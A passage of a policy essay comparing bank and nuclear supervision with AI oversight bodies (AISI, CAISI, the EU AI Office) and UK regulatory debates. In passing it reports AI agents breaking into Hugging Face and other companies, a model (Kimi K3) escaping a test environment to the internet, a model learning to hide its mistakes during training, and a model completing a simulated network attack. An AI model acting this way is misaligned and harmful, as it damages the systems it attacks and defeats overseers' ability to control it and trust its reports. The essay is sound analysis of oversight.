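Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had foreseen much of the trouble. According to the Fed's own review, published that April, they had criticised the bank's plans for coping with withdrawals in late 2021 and its board and risk management in 2022. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in three successive years, but did not make a formal finding about them until November 2022. They began preparing a memorandum of understanding in the summer of 2022 but had not issued it when the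 bank collapsed.

Part of the explanation is that the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors were slow to update their view of it. When it moved into a category with stricter supervision in 2021, a new team had to get to know it. The review also blames a change in policy. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision in July 2022, so he had some interest in blaming his predecessor's policy, but he also criticized the supervisors who worked under him.

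At Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank, government inspectors had access, legal powers and some of the right evidence, but waited for more before acting. An AI inspectorate would probably be tempted to wait too. The drawbacks of delaying a release are obvious and immediate, while the accident it might prevent is uncertain, and the company will have plenty of experts to argue that the evidence falls short.

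### How much capture is there?

A firm can capture its inspectors in two ways. In material capture, the inspector has something to gain from leniency, most obviously a well-paid job with the firm later. In cultural capture, she comes to see things as the firm does, perhaps without noticing, because she spends her days with its staff, respects them and depends on them for explanations.

Continuous supervision makes both more likely than occasional inspection does. The examiners know the firm's people well, they use a lot of judgement, and most of their decisions are secret. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He found that examiners were too deferential to the banks. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. That is one person's impression, but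 the New York Fed later moved examiners out of the banks' offices, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

The most careful study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), looked at smaller banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting. It compared the ratings the two gave the same bank under the same rules. The law fixes the rotation in advance, so neither can choose to inspect the healthier banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, which suggests that the leniency was a mistake and not just a difference in taste.

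The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The states seemed to give more weight to the health of the local economy, and to some extent they had fewer resources. So the examiners' leniency apparently had more to do with their employer's circumstances than with their own ambitions. This is relevant to AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, whose government would lose tax revenue if they did badly. A Californian inspectorate might be softer on them than a federal one for that reason alone. (A federal government that sees AI as a race with China could have its own reasons for leniency.)

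In 2019 the GAO examined how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank supervisor, protected itself against capture. The agency had policies to prevent it, but the GAO found weaknesses, including in what examiners had to record about their decisions. Without those records, it is hard to check later whether a bank talked an examiner out of a finding. The GAO was assessing safeguards, so its report doesn't establish how often capture occurs, and missing records make that harder for researchers to determine.

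Inspectors can fail through ignorance as well as capture. The inspectors at Davis-Besse who overlooked the acid seem not to have understood what they were looking at, whereas the officials who postponed the shutdown were worried about the company's costs. Moving inspectors between sites might make them less deferential, but they would know less about each site.

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

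Few industries have officials who follow individual firms all year round, because it costs a lot. Some supporters of doing this for AI argue that the expense is justified for nuclear power and large banks because accidents could be enormous, the firms are hard to understand, conditions change quickly and there are few firms to watch. They say that AI meets all four criteria. The criteria are reasonable, and each can be checked separately. Governments already supervise banks and reactors this way, but that doesn't prove it is worthwhile, since the arrangements grew partly out of public alarm after disasters.

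The potential size of AI accidents is the hardest to establish. The July attack did limited harm, and no AI accident has yet reached the scale of a banking crisis. Wills concedes that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, but treats this as an argument for supervision, because officials could watch for warning signs and build up knowledge now, and delay strict rules until there was evidence for them. This argument seems right for a modest inspectorate, whose costs would be small compared with the industry's. It is a weaker defence of long delays to releases, which could leave the public much worse off if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

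AI companies are hard to understand. Even METR and Redwood, which know the field better than most officials do, struggled with the Hugging Face messages. A permanent team would have time to learn how a developer's systems fit together before something went wrong, which a short visit doesn't allow. But the difficulty is also a reason to expect mistakes. Nuclear inspectors missed the significance of acid on a reactor lid, and an AI inspector could likewise miss the significance of a message board.

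The speed of change is a good argument against occasional inspection. A developer might begin using a more capable model internally the week after the inspectors left. Occasional tests are also easier to prepare for. But rapid change also makes continuous supervision less likely to succeed. Silicon Valley Bank failed after a period of very rapid growth, when its supervisors were struggling to keep up. An AI inspectorate that copied the timetable of bank supervision, with a year or more to settle each finding, would often be dealing with models that the company had already replaced.

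AI most clearly meets the condition of having few firms. Six companies signed the White House Accord. If an inspectorate gave each a team as large as the New York Fed's average, including the risk specialists, it would need about 126 inspectors, fewer than the NRC has at its reactors. The number of firms could grow if it became cheap to train dangerous models, and the inspectorate would then have to concentrate on the riskiest developers. One drawback of a small industry is that an inspector has few potential private employers besides the firms she inspects.

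### Measuring the risk

Nuclear and bank inspectors can rely on broadly agreed measures of danger, which AI inspectors lack. Nuclear engineers estimate how likely a reactor's core is to be damaged in a given year. If an inspector finds a broken pump, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can calculate roughly how much it adds to that probability and grade the finding accordingly. The worst grade, red, is for problems that add more than about one chance in 10,000 per year. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, with the legal minimum.

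Nobody can do this for a frontier model. Researchers can count how often a model deceives them in a test, but they don't agree on what a given rate implies about the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had similar trouble interpreting the evidence on how much AI was speeding up research.

Supporters of supervision reply that this makes officials with discretion more useful, because a legislature can't write a fixed limit for something nobody knows how to measure. They are right that a bad numerical limit could be worse than none, since a developer might concentrate on staying under it and neglect dangers it didn't capture. A numerical limit also failed at Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank breached its own interest rate limit, its managers changed the assumptions in their model, which improved the figures without making the bank safer.

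But discretion without measures creates problems too. An official who thinks a model is too dangerous to release will have to defend that judgement against a company that disagrees, possibly in court. The NRC hesitated to close Davis-Besse even though it had decades of engineering knowledge. An AI official with much less knowledge might hesitate longer. She might also delay a safe model, and it would be difficult to prove her wrong. It would also be hard to tell whether the inspectorate was effective, because researchers can't count prevented catastrophes the way they counted injuries in California.

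But inspectors can do much of their work without measuring the risk. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that the Federal Reserve leaves banks responsible for identifying and managing their own risks and checks that they have good procedures for doing so, although it assesses their financial strength separately. An AI inspector could likewise check a developer's monitoring, repairs and handling of alarms without first estimating how dangerous its models are.

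## What can today's government AI bodies do?

Three public bodies now assess frontier models: AISI in Britain, CAISI in the United States and the European Commission's AI Office. None has shareholders or depends on developers' fees, so they avoid the conflict of interest that spoiled the pollution audits in Gujarat. But AISI sees only what developers agree to show it. CAISI also needs developers' consent, and in 2026 the White House intervened in what it published and who led it. Only the AI Office has legal powers over developers, and it could not use them until 2 August 2026.

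| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; ministers created it | No statute of its own; the Commerce Department created it | The EU's AI Act |
| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Budget | About £66m a year | About $10m a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
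| Technical staff | More than 100 | Probably far fewer, given its budget | Some of a total staff of more than 125 in 2025 |
| Source of access | Developers' agreement | Developers' agreement | Law, for models on the EU market |
| Right to publish | Yes, within what it has agreed with developers | Subject to the White House's approval in practice | Yes, within legal limits on disclosing trade secrets |
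| Power to compel | None | None | Can demand documents, information and access to models, and fine companies that refuse |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |

### AISI

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to a September 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, which is also the source of the British and American budgets above, it is the best-funded agency in the world for testing frontier models. The column also mentions £240m that the government gave AISI in 2025, presumably to cover several years. Some of AISI's staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut, so a government body can evidently hire such people without matching their salaries.

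Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos Preview, a model that the company at first kept from the public because it was so good at hacking. AISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first look around to full control. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-protected company. The measurement was still valuable because it came from a body with no stake in Anthropic's sales. AISI published it in April, within days of Anthropic announcing the model.

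In July AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop or carry out cyberattacks, according to a letter that the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) sent to the US commerce secretary. In August the same model escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet, which suggests the warning was justified. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so testers don't need Moonshot's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers, so AISI can test them only by invitation.

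AISI therefore has no remedy if a developer refuses to provide a model, or provides it for a week when the tests need a month. It can't demand training records, question employees or delay a release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AISI had the expertise to investigate but no right to see the logs.

Developers have reasons to cooperate anyway. AISI's tests can reveal dangers that their own staff missed, and a company that shuts out a friendly government's testers might encourage that government to legislate. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the column's author that there should be a diverse set of evaluators and that AISI would be a good candidate. But AISI, like METR, has to be invited back. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the need for an invitation softens its reports. According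 to the column, staff talk privately about their worries over new systems, and many want the government to intervene more.

Ministers can also change AISI's job at any time. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the department that runs AISI announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Narrowing the work may have been sensible, since tests for help with biological weapons need different experts from tests for bias. However, Parliament did not vote on the change, and the minister in charge of AISI was also seeking closer ties with one of the companies that AISI tests.

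The Bloomberg columnist wants Britain to give AISI real authority, and asks what the point is of monitoring a dangerous technology if you can't stop anyone from building it. Monitoring is still of some use, because banks and hospitals learned from the Mythos result what sort of attack to prepare for. If AISI had legal powers, developers that now voluntarily show it unreleased models might become more guarded and share only what the law required. That risk seems worth taking if the law required them to share a lot, but under a weak statute AISI could see less than it does today.

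### The AI Office

The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole responsibility for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office does this work for it. The rules began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation. Providers of the most capable ones must also evaluate them, reduce any risks they pose to society at large, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

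The AI Office will usually begin an investigation by requesting documents or information. If the answers are inadequate, or it suspects a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company then has to provide access, which may include the source code. If the tests reveal a problem, the Commission can tell the company to comply with the rules or reduce the risk and, as a last resort, to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market.

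A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and it faces the same penalty for refusing access or giving misleading answers. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2bn, a serious amount but one it could easily pay from its cash. The power to take a model off the European market probably worries the richest developers more.

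Suppose a developer claims in its published safety report that its model almost never deceives users, and the AI Office doubts it. The office could demand the test results behind the claim and then run its own tests on the model, even if the developer objected. AISI could only run its own tests, and only if the developer agreed. An embedded evaluator might do both, within the scope the developer had accepted.

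The law is less useful for what happens inside a company, because it applies to models on the European market and mostly doesn't cover those a developer uses only internally. After the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office would have had a good claim to information about any model involved that OpenAI also sold in Europe, but probably a much weaker claim to the records of the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The law also doesn't provide for inspectors stationed at developers, so the AI Office would be unlikely to notice that one team had failed to pass a warning to another.

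The AI Office is not independent of politicians either. It belongs to the Commission, whose members also negotiate trade with the United States and want AI companies to invest in Europe. They might hesitate to withdraw an American model during a trade dispute. One of CAISI's official tasks is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the centre, which took this longer name in the autumn. After only a few months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether such pressure from the American government will work.

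The office may also have too few people to test several frontier models at once. Its staff of more than 125 included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and part of its job is to promote the use of AI in Europe. For such tests it would probably have to rely on outside experts, some of whom will also have worked for the developers.

### CAISI's changing job

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it and gave it a different purpose. In the Commerce Department's announcement, he complained that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security" and said they would no longer limit innovators. The centre would help companies test their systems and be their main point of contact in the government. Hatheway objects that a body with this role, working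 through voluntary agreements, isn't an independent evaluator. AISI works through voluntary agreements too, but only CAISI is instructed to serve the companies whose models it tests.

Hatheway accepts that the tests may be rigorous. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had wanted AI to develop without guardrails. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. Because no statute sets the terms of testing, a new administration can change them without asking Congress.

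### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, to lead CAISI, but he left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was then in dispute. The motive is less certain than the dismissal, because accounts of it seem to go back to the Post's unnamed sources. A recent job at a frontier developer can be a good reason not to put someone in charge of testing that developer's models. But the government could have checked his CV before appointing him, and if officials removed him because of the dispute with Anthropic, they were not protecting CAISI's independence.

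His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. Khanna suggests that the White House forced him out too. The Commerce Department says the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and no good public evidence contradicts that. Either way, CAISI had no permanent director when the summer's break-ins came to light. The head of NIST, three weeks into that job, was also running CAISI.

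Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and later took a post at OpenAI, makes a more serious claim. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June, he says the rest of CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared, and could not even communicate with other government agencies. Ball was repeating reports, not describing something he had seen. Khanna's letter makes several similar complaints, including that CAISI removed documents about its testing agreements from public view, but it doesn't mention a stop-work order. CAISI also evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, published the results on 1 May and announced its three new agreements a few days later, so an order may have stopped some of the work for some of the time but can't have stopped everything for the whole spring.

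### The June executive order

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It opens with a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation", but it also creates a system for the government to see frontier models early. Developers may choose to share certain new models with the government for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

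The order gives the main work to agencies other than CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency are to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and to decide which models it covers. The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A developer might therefore not learn what the government found in its own model, and the public would learn even less.

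There are sensible reasons to involve the NSA. It knows far more about cyberattacks than CAISI does, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But the NSA also spies on foreign computer networks, so it may want a model that is good at hacking for its own use. It could judge the danger to the public well and still have reasons not to disclose it. It also has no particular reason to ask whether a developer's managers ignore warnings.

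A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the new system was in place. CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by then, according to The Standing's summary of the report, *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). In *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, to let the centre publish where possible. Budd supports the NSA's involvement. He argues that published results help researchers improve their tests and warn American businesses about flaws in Chinese models.

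Only part of the ban lasted. CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in mid-June, and the joint findings on Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, though, and even these reports seem to omit whether the models repeat propaganda or censor their answers. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this in Chinese models, but Khanna cites reporting that it no longer publishes the findings. If the White House lets CAISI criticise foreign models more freely than American ones, the public will learn least about the models that most Americans use.

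### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The American government also stopped two frontier models in June, at least for a time, and CAISI seems to have had little to do with either decision. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 early in the month. The Commerce Department soon issued an export-control directive that in effect forced the company to take Fable and Mythos off the market (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). The government lifted the directive by the end of the month, when Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans.

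Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology goes to foreigners, including those in the United States. A company that offers a model to anyone online can't easily tell which users are foreign, which may be why an export rule cut off Americans' access to the models too. Export controls are an odd tool for the purpose because Congress designed them to keep technology from foreign rivals. They don't require anyone to show that a product is unsafe at home or to publish a test that the product must pass.

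OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a different case legally. Ball reported that OpenAI appeared to be limiting the model to a small number of American companies because the government had asked it to. That would be a request, not an order, and the June executive order describes its testing as voluntary. But refusing would have been risky, because the Commerce Department had just taken a rival's best model off the market. Ball called the result an involuntary licensing system in all but name.

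He had a stake in the subject if he was already considering a job at OpenAI, and the post carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the company's views. His complaint is still strong. He wrote that nobody, including the administration itself, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Holding a model back also prevents the developer from learning how its safeguards perform with real users. He accepts that the government was right to worry about catastrophic risks, and says he warned about them himself when he worked there.

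Ball also predicted that, until the government had a safety standard, it would refuse every request to release such a model to the general public. That was too pessimistic, since Fable was free to return within weeks. But the way the suspension ended supports his larger point. A minister said he was satisfied, and other developers could not tell from this what would satisfy him next time. A company with good connections might satisfy a minister more easily than one in dispute with the White House, as Anthropic had been in April.

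The United States, whose testing body has about $10m a year and no powers, also took some of the most forceful action against a frontier model. Lawmakers who give an agency the power to stop an activity often worry that it will be too timid to use that power, as the NRC was at Davis-Besse. The Commerce Department was willing to act, but it had no inspector whose findings it could use to explain why the model had to stop and what would allow it to start again.

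### Proposals to strengthen CAISI

Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of Congress from California, has called for a law making CAISI a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk. In June, OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline.

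Under that scheme, CAISI's budget would matter almost as much as its legal powers. If several developers finished models in the same month and CAISI had staff to test only one or two, developers could sell the rest untested without breaking any rule. A government that disliked the tests could make them meaningless by cutting the staff. Khan also notes that CAISI would develop some of its methods with the firms it measures, including ways to tell how much AI is speeding up its own development. Leaving the firms out would probably produce worse tests, because they understand the subject best, but their involvement means they would help decide what counts as dangerous.

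Khan suggests that government inspectors could do the work instead of the private assessors that OpenAI wants to license. She thinks this could be quicker and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. She is probably right about speed, because nobody would have to create a market of private assessors first. Whether it would be more independent depends on how well the law protected the inspectors from the sort of treatment CAISI received in 2026.

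### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. Clayton spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator and is not an AI researcher, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes.

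The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Ferguson's commission was reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers, and he now also helps lead a body whose declared purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. He may be able to do both jobs fairly, but a developer under investigation could reasonably hope that his role in the force would make the commission more lenient.

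Trump gave the force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the force will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. This could be useful, because no agency had a clear duty to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. But a review limited to existing powers is unlikely to produce an inspectorate, which would need new ones. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests he will be wary of anything that slows American developers down.

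CAISSI has issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, which NIST published under the new terminology. Developers would be wise to follow it after the summer's break-ins, but they are not required to.

The White House has also moved to take closer control of CAISSI. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. The move could give technical experts more influence, which would be welcome if the White House means to restrict models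 again. It would also put them under Cairncross, who in June had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing.

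## Why not leave the job to existing sector regulators?

Instead of setting up another AI body, a government could leave the work to existing regulators, as Britain has chosen to do. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI and none devoted to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They include the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medicines and medical devices.

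### The case for sector regulators

The harm an AI model does depends on what people use it for. A wrong number in a summary of a novel hurts nobody, but a wrong number in a suggested dose of chemotherapy could kill a patient unless a doctor or pharmacist notices. A medicines regulator knows how such errors happen in hospitals and what usually catches them, which an expert on AI models probably wouldn't.

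Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 that regulators understand the risks to consumers and the state of competition in their own industries, so the government wants them to control most AI at the point of use (Hansard, 2026). In the same debate, Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, discussed a strike in March in which American weapons hit a primary school in southern Iran and killed more than 150 people. She said that nobody had updated the target database and that the system was making 1,000 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to check, though people were quick to blame AI. If she is right, testing the AI alone would not have prevented the deaths, because the fault lay in how the military used it.

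Sector regulators also have legal powers now, whereas a new body would need an act of Parliament. Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single AI regulator, cited the Online Safety Act as a warning of how many years that can take. Existing powers can change what even the largest companies do. Google announced in June that it would give publishers more control over how their work is used, as Britain's competition regulator brought in binding rules for its search business.

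But sector regulators' powers can go unused. A committee of MPs complained in January 2026 that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, although more than 75% of British financial firms already used it. CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems* reports that the two regulators can investigate outside suppliers that the financial system depends on, including AI companies, once the government designates those suppliers. More than a year after the scheme began, the government had not designated any.

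### When might Britain legislate?

Britain's policy has changed little since Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. The Conservatives preferred to rely on existing regulators, and the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed with them in 2024, as its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* records. Labour then promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced them by May 2026, when it announced its plans for new laws.

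The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, discussed legislation with Reuters in August, a few days after Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three companies. Sandle reports in *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* that the government would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough. Narayan said he cared about outcomes and didn't want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", and pointed out that AISI sees almost every Western frontier model before release.

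His remarks did not make clear what would persuade him to legislate. The Conservative government had been more specific, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. It would act if existing measures had become inadequate, it doubted that every relevant company would carry out voluntary ones, and existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. It also wanted a targeted remedy ready. The July attack on Hugging Face, carried out mostly by a model never meant for release, is fairly good evidence that existing measures were inadequate.

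By September a government spokesperson had said that "we should not assume" existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). But in October Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that ministers were struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The addition would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, Britain could have the legal power to inspect AI companies but no inspectorate to do it. The proposal suggests that some ministers no longer think the existing regulators' powers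 are enough.

### What sector regulators would miss

Hospitals, banks and railways can all use the same frontier model. Suppose that model sometimes hides its mistakes, as OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol learning to do during training. The medicines regulator might see a few odd diagnoses, and the financial regulator a few odd loan decisions. Each could reasonably treat them as faults in one company's product. Someone inspecting the developer would have a better chance of finding the common cause.

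Sector regulators also have little reason to examine a model before anyone in their sector uses it. OpenAI's agents were not being used in medicine or lending when they attacked Hugging Face. The ICO said afterwards that it was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and was monitoring the hacking incidents, according to ITPro's *Reports*. It could ask whether the agents had exposed personal data, but whether OpenAI had isolated them properly is a much wider question, which would matter even if they had touched no personal data.

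There are also too few experts to spread across sector regulators. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think that any oversight body's scarcest resource, after access to the models, will be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. In January the British government asked 19 regulators for plans to enable safe innovation with AI. If it divided AISI's technical staff of just over 100 equally among them, each would get five or six people. The New York Fed has used about four times that number, including its own risk specialists, to supervise one large bank.

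Different regulators could also make conflicting demands. For example, the ICO might want a developer to delete records of patients' conversations quickly, while the MHRA might want them kept in case a patient later came to harm. Lawyers could probably settle that conflict, but a developer that sells to every industry would face many more, and no regulator would have the authority to decide which demand took priority.

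### Parliament's call for a single regulator

On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single, independent regulator. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* gives the committee's main reasons. British law mostly applies once somebody uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. Regulators can't test a system before release or stop a dangerous one from being released. The committee also found the law so fragmented that people harmed by an AI decision might struggle to challenge it.

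The ICO was less worried about its own field, telling the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. A regulator has an interest in saying that its powers are adequate, but the ICO may well be right about privacy. The committee's argument is stronger for dangers that arise before release, which no existing regulator is responsible for preventing.

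Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator could lack specialist knowledge of different industries and impose the same rules on all of them. Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords that no single regulator could cover business, health, education, defence and the media. This seems a good argument against moving all AI regulation into one body, but it is a weak one against an inspectorate for a handful of developers, because the inspectors would not need to know how a school or a hospital works.

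Another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has proposed something closer to such an inspectorate, a statutory regulator for high-risk AI systems that would be separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This division of work might help keep developers open with AISI, at least until its findings led to enforcement.

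The government was due to answer the human rights committee by 14 November. The deadline passed "with no commitments", according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry and supports new laws. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports that the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had already warned that a wait-and-see approach would mean noticing the growing risks too late.

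At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. He wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check how developers manage their risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announces a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and offers AISI's help to companies that want their models evaluated. It doesn't promise a British regulator. Burnham seems to agree with both parliamentary committees about the danger, while relying in Britain on companies to accept AISI's help.

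### Separating safety from promotion

The cabinet committee is meant to promote AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers. Many British bodies now have similar dual roles. The department that runs AISI also tries to attract AI investment, and regulators were asked in the January letters how they would enable innovation. Governments gave one body both tasks in nuclear power and offshore oil, and later regretted it.

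From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and decide whether the plants were safe. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the government's own nuclear experts doubted that the plants' emergency cooling would work as well as the commission assumed. The commission had a reason to play down those doubts because it wanted more reactors built. Congress abolished it in 1974. A new energy research agency took over promotion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety.

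The NRC inherited most of its staff and rules from the old commission's regulatory side. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. More than twenty years later, the NRC postponed the shutdown at Davis-Besse largely to save the company money. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but the split can't be the only reason, because the NRC and the industry both changed their practices greatly after that accident.

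The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, had a more direct financial conflict. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year for the government from offshore production, and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing an enormous oil spill. A presidential commission concluded in January 2011 that revenue had taken priority over safety, and that the service also lacked the training and expertise to regulate deepwater drilling.

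The Interior Department split the service into three bodies, one each for leasing, revenue and safety. The safety bureau stayed inside the department, although the presidential commission had wanted it to be more independent, with a fixed-term director. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement. The split removed the conflict over revenue, but it could not give inspectors expertise in how deep-water wells fail.

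Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by parliament found that the agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power. The commission blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners can decide without the economy ministry's approval. In principle, its staff can't return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

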